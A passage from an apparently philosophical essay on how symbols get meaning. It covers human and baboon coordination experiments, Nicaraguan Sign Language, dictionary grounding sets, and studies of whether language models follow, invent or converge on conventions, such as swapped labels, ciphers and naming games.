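Ida already had a language, whereas the players in some laboratory games have no shared signs for the task. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) had ten pairs of adults play a video game from separate places. Each player moved a dot around four rooms and saw only the room their dot was in. A pair won a round if the two dots ended up in the same room after at most one move each. Players who guessed would win half the time, but a loss subtracted twice as many points as a win added.

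The players could send each other marks by moving a stylus on a pad. The marks drifted down the screen and soon faded, so letters, numerals and most pictures came out unrecognisable. Even so, nine of the ten pairs solved the game, after 76 minutes on average. Galantucci then tested eight of those pairs for five minutes without the pad and five minutes with it. They lost an average of 16.5 points without it and gained 22.5 with it, so their success depended on the signs.

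The pairs invented different codes. Some numbered the rooms and drew the matching number of lines. One pair drew a stroke for each corner of the icon on a room's floor, so three strokes meant the room with the triangle. Two pairs showed a room's horizontal position by where they held the stylus. This gave two rooms the same sign, but the players coped because they also knew where their own dots were and how the rooms were connected. The choice of code was arbitrary in that several worked, though three strokes resemble a triangle more than the word "horse" resembles a horse.

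In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign sometimes for the room he was in and sometimes for the room he was about to enter. He misread his signs when his partner copied them and used them consistently, and he ignored his partner's attempts to give them fixed meanings. After more than 160 minutes, the pair had plenty of signs but no consistent convention, and their score was close to zero.

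Most of the pairs learned signs during play. A player would see an unfamiliar mark, move at random, happen to find the partner, and conclude that the mark might have something to do with that room. Four pairs stopped playing and toured the rooms together, giving each room a sign while both players were there. They solved the game in 15 to 48 minutes, while the other successful pairs needed at least 80. But a naming tour comes close to an explicit agreement, because it works only if each player realises that the other is trying to name something.

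In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) used a larger sample of 152 people and gave them letters to combine. The two players in a pair saw the same geometrical figures, and each player assigned a string of letters to every figure. In every round, the computer picked a sender and a figure, and both players earned money if their strings for that figure matched. The sender paid for each letter, which made short strings worthwhile.

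Many pairs failed to reach a common code. With two or three letters, 5 of 19 pairs succeeded, compared with 28 of 57 with more letters, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Pairs did better when one player led and the other followed, because the players were then less likely to swap codes and remain mismatched.

Some codes had a grammar. A pair might use R for a circle, S for a triangle, M for a dot and Z for a cross, so that RM meant a circle with a dot in it. A grammar brought no particular advantage when the same figures kept returning. But in one version, each of 36 combinations of shape, colour and inner mark appeared only once. Five of the 17 pairs in that version developed a grammar, and each earned more than any of the other 12. They averaged 635 units, against 211 for the rest.

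These five pairs could use the parts of a message to understand a combination they had never seen, which Freeborn's standard learners couldn't do. But Selten and Warglien point out that all their subjects already knew how to use language. The subjects knew from their own languages that a string can have meaningful parts.

Bruner et al. (2015), in *David Lewis in the Lab*, had people play Lewis's signalling game. Small groups quickly gave the signals meanings when there were two equally likely states. They did so less often when there were more states or one state was more likely than the other. The urn-learning machines had trouble in the same two cases, so people may be solving the game partly by simple trial and error.

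### How a movement first becomes a signal

The players in these games knew which marks were messages, because the experimenters had given them a pad or a set of letters. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, removed this help. Each player moved a stick figure around a box of four coloured squares. Each could see both figures move, but only the colours in their own box. They scored a point if they finished on the same colour, and the boxes always shared at least one colour. They could communicate only by moving, but they also had to move to reach a square.

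Seven of 12 pairs found a way to communicate. Five of these pairs described much the same history:

1. Both players got into the habit of going to one colour, usually red.
2. A player who had no red square did something pointless, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box.
3. The partner took this to mean something like "no red" and chose another colour.
4. After several such rounds, both players settled on the same second choice, say blue.
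5. The movement then meant blue, and the players soon found movements for the other two colours.

The red habit created an expectation, though it wasn't a signal, and the partner noticed when a movement departed from it. To test whether the habit mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues changed the rules for another 12 pairs. After a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never in both boxes in the next round, so always going to red no longer worked. Only two pairs succeeded, although any code from the first version would still have worked once a pair had it.

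In 17 of the 24 pairs, somebody tried to signal by repeating a movement. The partner recognised the signal in all six pairs that had a habitual colour, but in only three of the 11 that didn't.

Malcomson complains that Lewis doesn't explain how anyone first comes to treat a mark as a signal. A partial answer is that people can begin with a meaningless regularity and then depart from it in a way that others notice. But the player in the second step already knew that she had no red square and wanted her partner to know it. The movement got its first meaning from that thought, and her partner understood it by wondering why anyone would move so oddly.

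### From pairs to populations

A language also has to work between strangers. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited groups of 24, 48 and 96 people online and showed them a picture of a face. In each round, the computer paired people up, and both partners proposed a name for the face at the same time. Each gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, and nobody told them how many others were playing.

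When players could meet anyone in their group, every group settled on a single name. All 24 people in the smallest groups were using the same name by about the 22nd round, and the group of 96 took a similar number of rounds. When each person could meet only the same four partners, different names took hold in different parts of the group. These players matched more often at first, but the most popular name reached only a third of the group on average.

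So a convention can spread through a population even if nobody is trying to spread it and nobody can see the whole group. The result also supports the naming-game simulations, which had predicted the difference between the networks. But the players already knew what names were, so the experiment explains how a group settles on one name, not how a sound becomes a name in the first place.

Languages can also acquire structure that nobody planned. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) taught people made-up words for pictures of moving coloured shapes. They then tested each learner on all the pictures, including some the learner hadn't seen, and taught the answers to the next person. In one version, the language lost most of its words, so one word covered many pictures. In another, the experimenters removed such ambiguous words before passing the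 language on, and the surviving words developed parts for colour, shape and movement, even though the learners were only trying to reproduce what they had been taught.

The words for categories may be more arbitrary than the categories themselves. A community may be free to choose the sound "horse" but much less free to put horses and teapots in one category. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola asked people to name unfamiliar shapes. Small groups categorized the shapes differently from one another, while larger groups arrived at similar categories without any contact between them. This fits the observation that large, independent societies often have similar categories.

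### Conventions among baboons

Unlike the players in all these studies, baboons can't speak. CNRS's *Experiment gives rise to social conventions between baboons* (2021) describes a French experiment in which pairs of baboons saw the same two coloured squares and got a reward only if both chose the same one. Within about three days the whole group shared a ranking of the colours, for example choosing pink over light blue and yellow over either. They did almost as well when they could no longer see each other, so they weren't just copying.

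Anthony Formaux, who led the study, told AFP that the researchers didn't know how the animals had come to agree (*Baboons can reproduce social conventions*, 2021). Mohan and Biro note in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026) that it is unclear how far, if at all, the baboons treated the task as coordination. Each baboon might just have learned which colours tended to bring food.

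Mohan and Biro gave the same task to 40 pairs of students, using seven colours, which allow 21 possible pairings. Nineteen pairs of students developed a shared ranking within 294 trials. The researchers told half of the pairs that matching choices earned points, and told the other half only that the result depended on both players. Nine pairs in one half and ten in the other developed a ranking, but the informed pairs took 151 trials on average to reach one, while the uninformed pairs took 70.

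Only 19 pairs succeeded, so we shouldn't make too much of the delay. Still, the result counts against the idea that people must understand a coordination problem before they can solve it. In a second stage, some experienced players returned and played with newcomers. The experienced players passed on a way of coordinating, and these pairs formed conventions faster than two beginners did, without adopting the experienced player's old ranking.

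Choosing yellow over pink is a convention but not a symbol, because it doesn't stand for anything. The baboon study is therefore evidence about how arbitrary choices become shared, and only indirectly about how meanings do. The baboons also wanted the food, whereas the awning machines don't want anything.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

A new language emerged in Nicaragua among deaf children who had no shared language. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. Many used home signs, the gestures that a deaf child develops with hearing relatives. A special-education centre opened in Managua in 1977, followed by a vocational school, and by 1983 the two had about 400 deaf pupils. Teachers tried to teach them Spanish, with little success. Outside lessons, the children built a shared set of signs from their different gestures, and younger children learned these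 signs and made them more systematic.

Galantucci (2009) notes that researchers have studied such languages extensively, and cites a 2004 study by Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek. The study asked deaf Nicaraguans of different ages to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. When hearing Spanish speakers gestured, they showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the oldest signers often did the same. Signers who had joined the community later usually made separate signs for rolling and going down, which they could combine with other signs to describe different events.

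Nicaraguan children could not have used Spanish to agree on their signs, so their language is better evidence against the agreement problem than laboratory studies of adults. But nobody can repeat the events under different conditions. Bohn, Kachel and Tomasello (2019) studied a similar process on a small scale by having children convey messages to a partner over a muted video call. The children invented gestures that became more arbitrary with reuse, and they began to combine these gestures to convey more complicated messages. This experiment can be repeated under different conditions, but the children in it could already speak.

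The Nicaraguan children also had relevant abilities and experience before they had a shared code. They could recognise people and objects, they wanted to tell each other things, and many had used home signs to communicate with their families.

### How few words a dictionary needs

Harnad and his colleagues have measured how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest from a dictionary. They diagram a dictionary by drawing an arrow from each word to every word it helps define, leaving out grammatical words such as "not" and "with". A set of words is a grounding set if someone who knew only those words could learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

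Here is a dictionary of five words.

| Word | Definition | Words the reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| water | what is in rain and is wet | rain, wet |
| rain | water from above | water |
| wet | with water on it | water |
| dry | not wet | wet |
| drought | when it is dry, without rain | dry, rain |

A reader who knows none of these words can't begin. If she knows only "water", she can learn "rain" and "wet", then "dry", and finally "drought". So "water" alone is a grounding set. If she knows only "rain", she is stuck, because "water" and "wet" each require the other.

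"Water" is enough because it belongs to both the circle with "rain" and the circle with "wet". In general, a set is a grounding set if it includes at least one word from every circle in the dictionary. Once the reader knows those words, no circle remains among the others, so there is always another word whose definition she can understand until she has learned them all. She must know every word in a definition to understand it, which is a stricter requirement than in the theorem about self-grounding.

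To find a smallest grounding set, researchers first remove words that don't help to define anything. Here they remove "drought", and then "dry", which had helped to define only "drought". The remaining words, "water", "rain" and "wet", form a set called the Kernel. The Kernel is always a grounding set, but usually not the smallest. In this example it has three words, although one would be enough.

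*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to four English dictionaries. The Kernels made up between 7% and 12% of the words, and the smallest grounding sets about 1%, which would be about 700 words in a dictionary of 70,000. A real dictionary has a huge number of different smallest sets, just as a learner could break the circle between "shy" and "timid" by knowing either word. People tend to learn Kernel words earlier than other words and to use them more often.

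The result makes Harnad's proposal more plausible, because a child wouldn't have to learn most of her vocabulary through the senses. But the smallest sets also include words for things that nobody could point to. About half of each set comes from the Core, a large group of Kernel words that all lead to one another through their definitions. Core words are less concrete, on average, than the other Kernel words. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains that the Core can't define the rest of the dictionary by itself, so a learner also needs words from the smaller groups around it.

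The percentages are also approximate, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order in definitions. They would therefore treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) try to improve on this by translating definitions into diagrams that separate some of a word's senses, such as "admonish" meaning to warn and "admonish" meaning to scold. They note that finding the smallest sets can take impractically long for large dictionaries.

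Better software could make the count more accurate, but it couldn't explain how the first words get their meaning, which was Harnad's original question. The method measures how much of a vocabulary can be defined using the rest, and it assumes a reader who already understands grammar and knows what a definition is.

### Whether the analogy holds

The human evidence shows that the agreement problem can be solved. Players, schoolchildren and strangers on the internet all developed shared signs without first having a shared code for them. In each case, something outside the circle helped determine the answer, such as the weather, the layout of some rooms or a sum of money.

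But the participants could also see the rooms, wanted to win and thought about what their partners were doing. Someone who denies that machines can mean anything by their words can therefore accept all these results and argue that the circle in language is harmless only because speakers' thoughts already have meaning, which gives their words meaning. On this view, the words of a machine without such thoughts would mean nothing. The experiments can't refute this, because every human participant has a mind.

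A defender of grounding can reply that these mental abilities may have developed through the use of words. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children first use words to direct other people and be directed by them, and later use the same words silently to direct themselves. If he is right, some of the thinking that adults bring to a signalling game began as conversation.

According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson made the stronger claim that only creatures in communication with others can think at all, though the article raises questions about how much his arguments prove. One of those arguments concerns what he called triangulation. When a child sees a table, her response has many causes, including the table, the light striking her eyes and the signals in her nerves. If a second person responds to the same table, and the two also respond to each other, their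 lines of sight meet at the table. Davidson thought that only such an arrangement makes it a fact that the child is thinking about the table and not about something in her eyes. *Davidson's Holism* treats triangulation as a development of the principle of charity and as arguably the central idea of his later work.

If thought requires communication, as Davidson claims, the opponent can't say that thoughts came first and gave words their meaning. But Davidson's claim makes thought and language depend on each other, so neither can fully explain how the other began. It is also hard to believe that a deaf child who had few people to communicate with had no thoughts about tables. Davidson could say that her home signs were enough communication, but then thought would require much less than a language.

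A weaker version of the reply seems better. Simple abilities make simple communication possible, which leads to richer thoughts, and these make further communication possible. This is a causal loop over time, so it isn't vicious, but it needs a beginning. The creatures at the beginning must at least be able to tell some things apart, prefer some outcomes to others, and change their behaviour when it fails, all of which baboons can do.

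Whether the analogy supports symbol grounding then depends on whether those first abilities already involve meaning. If a baboon's desire for food is already about food, in the sense that matters to Harnad, meaning came before any convention and we have to explain it another way, perhaps by natural selection, as Millikan does. If the desire isn't yet about anything, creatures that started without meaning acquired it through use, and the opponent needs a different reason to think that a machine couldn't.

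## Language models: symbols learned from human conventions

The Nicaraguan children had to build a shared language, but a language model joins one that people already keep. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text by people who use "horse" for horses, so it never faces the agreement problem. It ends up using words much as people do, without a body, a childhood or any obvious wish to be understood. If the circle of usage and meaning is harmless only for creatures with thoughts and senses, a language model is a good test case, because it has the usage and may lack the rest. (An interpretation is an assignment of meanings here.)

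*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes how language models are trained. A program divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The model uses these vectors to estimate how likely each possible token is to come next. The program then adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next would have been more likely. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "horse" and "pony", end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "horse" is not arbitrary.

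The word is still arbitrary. If we swapped "horse" and "teapot" throughout the training text, a model trained on the new text would predict it as well as the old model predicted the original, and the two words would have exchanged vectors. As with the awning, a complete swap does no harm inside the system. But if an ordinary English speaker asked the new model how to make tea, it might tell her to warm the horse. The patterns in the text don't determine which word is about which thing, so if the model's words are about anything, we need to explain what connects them to it.

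### The octopus argument

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn what language means from its form alone. They took meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. In their best-known example, two English speakers, here called Ann and Ben, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus, which knows nothing about life on land, taps the cable and learns to predict Ben's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers Ann itself.

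The octopus handles small talk well. When Ann describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, it can get away with saying it's a great idea. But when a bear attacks and Ann asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to suggest. Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its answers were useless.

The octopus argument hasn't held up as a prediction about what models would be able to do. Current models give sensible advice about bears because their training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two castaways would write. In 2021, *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* cited evidence that models build representations of the situations and things a text describes. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, calls their language indistinguishable from people's in many activities,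 including translation and dialogue. Many models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so they are no longer in quite the octopus's position.

Even if the octopus always gave good advice, we could still ask whether "bear" meant anything to it. Harnad thinks it wouldn't. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he calls language models "ungrounded tools (like dictionaries) for the grounded user". For a system's words to be grounded, he thinks, it must be able to deal with the things they refer to as well as a person can, and for longer than a ten-minute test. Giving a language model to a robot that had learned a few categories through its senses would be like giving a dictionary to a toddler. On Harnad's view, the meaning of a model's words is entirely derived.

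### Words that belong to a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that a model's training text is more than form. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the pattern isn't about anybody. Now suppose that Luke, a student, texts you the same sentence. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which said the same thing. Luke's sentence is false, because Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. But it is false *about Peano*, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

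Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word is still connected to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. A model that learned the word from the same sentence as Luke would have got it through the same chain. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of experience doesn't prevent a model's words from referring to things.

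Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, and membership may require an intention to use the words as the community does. Children can have this intention without ever thinking about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have it too, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

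They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably say that his words refer to things. This is good evidence that someone can refer to Peano without ordinary contact with the world, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and apparently wants to get out.

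In the terms used here, the meaning that Mandelkern and Linzen defend is derived. The model gets it from other people and may have no access to the history that supplies it, although the meaning doesn't depend on who is reading. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise this limit, since they distinguish what a word refers to from what its speaker refers to. The name "Peano" in a photocopy of Luke's message also refers to Peano, and for the same reason, yet nobody thinks the name means anything to the photocopier. Unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences, but we can't tell from the history of its words whether that difference is enough for them to mean something to the model.

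### Training as a source of meaning

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a similar doubt. A causal link that a model merely inherits from human speakers may not give its words intrinsic meaning, unless learning or selection has also given the model functions that involve the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some models do have such functions. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding:

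- *Referential* grounding connects a state with the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with perception and movement.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word with other words.
- *Communicative* grounding is what the people in a conversation establish as shared between them.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects a statement with a source of facts, such as a database.

Harnad's question is about referential grounding, although his answer relies on sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can have the first without the second. They also think visual input isn't enough for referential grounding. A model that learns which captions go with which pictures has learned a pattern across two kinds of input, but it may still lack whatever makes its states about the things in the pictures.

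Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer draws on theories like Millikan's, in which a state's meaning comes partly from its history. Developers often train a model further by adjusting it to produce answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because Canberra is the capital, this training can favour internal states that track that fact, even if many people write "Sydney". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models, including some that learn only from text, have states with intrinsic meaning. They don't claim that these models understand language or know what they mean.

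The argument is weakest in its reliance on raters, because their selection depends on other people's wishes, as it did for the factory that copied awnings for its customers. Taddeo and Floridi's ban on borrowed meaning would exclude ratings for the same reason. But parents correct children's words too, and if correction by others made meaning derived, much of a child's vocabulary would have only derived meaning. The difference may be that a child also has needs, such as hunger, that don't come from other people's preferences. Whether the model's meaning is intrinsic therefore depends on whether a function that comes from other people's preferences can become the model's own.

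### Symbol use by degrees

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, the DeepMind researchers Adam Santoro, Andrew Lampinen and their colleagues ask how, rather than whether, a system takes part in the conventions that give symbols meaning. It may pick up existing conventions, make new ones, fit a symbol into a wider system of symbols, change a symbol's meaning on purpose, or explain how meaning guides its reasoning. Each ability comes in degrees, and a young child can learn a word long before she can invent a useful one.

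They judged the models of 2021 to be good at picking up conventions but mostly passive. A model could use a made-up verb correctly after reading its definition, but there was little evidence that it would invent a term because it needed one. They suggested that better evidence would be a team of agents inventing terms to keep their opponents from following the conversation.

On their view, symbols have no intrinsic meaning, but a model could become one of the interpreters for whom a symbol has meaning. A word that the model only repeats would have derived meaning, but if the model helped settle what a word means, that meaning would depend partly on what the model did. This makes the line between intrinsic and derived meaning less sharp, and it makes it worth testing whether models can follow an unfamiliar convention and whether they can form a new one.

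### Following a new convention

Suppose we show a model eight sentences from film reviews, with the favourable ones marked "negative" and the unfavourable ones marked "positive", and ask it to label a ninth. If it follows the new convention, it will call praise "negative". Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reports that Wei and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that very large models could eventually adopt the new convention but smaller ones couldn't.

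Krishna Kumar repeated the test on eight models that anyone can download, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One, a version of Llama 3.1, labelled 90% of the film sentences correctly with no examples and 93% with eight ordinary examples. After eight swapped examples, 47% of its labels followed the ordinary convention and 53% followed the new one. This is close to chance, so the model had largely abandoned the old convention without adopting the new one.

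Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can't change what labels mean for models of this size. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that are correct by both conventions, and the two conventions give every sentence opposite labels, so it would be zero for any model. The other results look more like slow progress towards the new convention. One swapped example lowered the model's accuracy on judging reviews by 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40.

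Other experiments also suggest that "can't" is too strong. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned swapped labels for financial news, though it needed many more examples than it needed to take on a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including those with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels on some tasks.

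A direct instruction can also change which word a model uses. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes a test with 870 pairs of words. In one example, the model was told that "letter" means mouse and had to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, these instructions raised the probability of the new word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

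*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares a consistent convention with an inconsistent one, as the awning example does and the tests above do not. One version of the test replaced each chosen word with the same unrelated word every time, so that "school" might always become "apple". The other replaced the same words but picked a new substitute at random each time, which left no code to work out. The models received 20 examples with correct answers and then had to answer a new question. The table gives their accuracy in telling favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews when the code covered 60% of the vocabulary.

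| Model | Random substitutes | Consistent substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Even with random substitutes, the models did better than chance, because they could still read the other words. The gap between the columns is the gain from consistency. Across four models and four tasks, consistency raised accuracy in 13 of the 16 comparisons, made no difference in one and slightly reduced it in two. With 50 examples, Llama's gain on the Amazon reviews rose to 10 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was more accurate in both conditions but gained no more from consistency. So these models can make some use of a code that nobody had used before, but far less than a patient human codebreaker could.

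A model can also represent a convention without being able to use it. In an experiment described in *ICLR* (2025), researchers placed unrelated words on the squares of a grid and showed a model long sequences of neighbouring words. After enough of these, the model's vectors suddenly rearranged to match the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models could use such an arrangement in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They gave models examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked for the partner of another word.

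Small open models got only about 40% right on a four-by-four grid, although their vectors matched its layout. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates, some of the models got more than 75% right. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two of the leading models of 2025, did better than the small ones when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Gemini made almost no mistakes once it had the coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if the model has it but can't use it for the task, as if Machine 1 sent the right letter but Machine 2 didn't use it.

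### Settling on a name

Players in a naming game have no convention to follow until they form one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, took the game that Centola and Baronchelli had tried with people and adapted it for 24 copies of a single model. In each interaction, two copies picked from the same ten letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy was given a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

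For each of the four models tested, groups of copies came to agree on one letter, and groups of up to 200 copies could do so too. When the full alphabet was available, they always chose A, because each copy already preferred it. Without A, different runs could end with different letters, though some letters won more often than others.

The letters weren't fully interchangeable even when a model had no initial preference. Offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 began by picking each about half the time. After a copy had failed to match twice, playing M against Q and then Q against M, it picked M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. If the letters were arbitrary to the model, these figures would be equal. Such differences drew whole groups towards M. The model responds to the letters' shapes and to whatever its training associated with them, although an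 outside reader could relabel Q and M without changing anything.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspect that the models were repeating what they had learned about such experiments. They described the game to 14 models and asked about it. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy, and many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing.

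In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population, and every answer was one partner. If each copy had kept to its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. A few copies that always played a rival letter could also overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the others were reproducing an outcome they already knew.

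This is a good reply about how the group reaches agreement. But the models learned from people's writing what partners, points and matching are, and they needed that knowledge to play. Human players also have this knowledge, and Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach an equilibrium in coordination games. So we learn less from these experiments about how conventions could start from nothing than we did from the machines with urns.

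Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 smaller models, and ten of them formed conventions. In five of these, the copies matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy the list in a different order, these five models took 75 to 129 interactions to meet the test for a convention, instead of the minimum of 50. They still settled on the same name as before, so the copies must have shared a preference for the name itself as well as using its position.

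The name was a focal point for the copies, as Grand Central Station is for people deciding where to meet in New York. Copies of one model are more alike in their default choices than any two people are, so agreement between them is easier to reach and less impressive. If each copy would have kept using the name whatever the others did, their agreement would not be a convention in Lewis's sense.

Bin Tareaf tested this by adding copies that always used a rival name. With seven of the models, the group switched to that name once it had enough of these committed copies. For two of the seven, 20% of the group was enough, while the other five switched only at 30% or more. In people, the threshold is about 25%. With two other models, the group never switched, even at 40%. So for most of the models, the agreement did depend on what the others in the group were doing. It could also depend on trivial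 details. One model formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described its character, but in none when a table gave the same description.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, left less of the game to the model. A listener only had to answer yes or no when asked whether to add a word to its list, and an ordinary program did the rest. De Nobili and colleagues report that groups of all three models they tried always reached agreement, but in their own results, copies of one model at the least random setting still hadn't agreed after 175,000 interactions. Those copies held more than 30 words each on average for much of the run.

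### Whether a further question remains

The "names" in the games with letters don't name anything, so a group that settles on M has a convention but not yet a symbol, as was the case with the baboons. Swapped labels do stand for something, since "negative" marks a kind of review, but for a model that has only text, the reviews are also just text.

The scores also fit each rival account. Harnad can say that a model follows "letter means mouse" the way the man in Searle's room would follow a new page of instructions. Coelho Mollo and Millière can expect the same answers from a model whose states have intrinsic meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen's account is about where words come from, which accuracy doesn't measure. The points in a naming game also don't give the model a stake in the outcome, whereas food gave the baboons one, because losing 50 points only changes a line in the model's next prompt.

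Some people would say that once we know how a model uses a word, how it came to do so and what it can do as a result, there is no additional fact about whether the word means anything to it. Havlík comes close to this view. He points out that we have no test, independent of our own judgement, for telling a system that understands from one that only behaves as if it did. He argues that language models really understand language rather than merely simulating understanding. He says that even a program that manipulates symbols by rule has to identify each symbol and its position, and he counts this as a minimal kind of meaning. He also reports Anders Søgaard's argument that people can understand language unconsciously, so a lack of consciousness wouldn't show a lack of understanding.

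The lack of a test doesn't show that there is no difference. Stars had a chemical composition in 1800, when nobody could test for it. A better argument that there is no difference is that we don't ask people for anything more than correct use. If a colleague always used "horse" correctly, it would be strange to wonder whether the word meant anything to her.

But we trust a colleague's words partly because she has a brain like ours and learned them in a world with horses in it. A language model learned by predicting what people write, so it would sound as if words meant something to it whether or not they did. Its small gain from a consistent code is better evidence of what it can do with symbols than a page of fluent conversation about horses, because it couldn't have copied that code from anyone.

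People who think no further question remains can accept this, because it is advice about finding out how a model uses words. But if, as they think, use, history and abilities are all that matter, it is hard to deny that the letter A means at least a little to Machine 2, which opens the awning when it receives an A. Someone who thinks symbol use comes in degrees may not mind that. Harnad would say we had changed the subject, because he wanted to explain the meaning that words have in our own heads.
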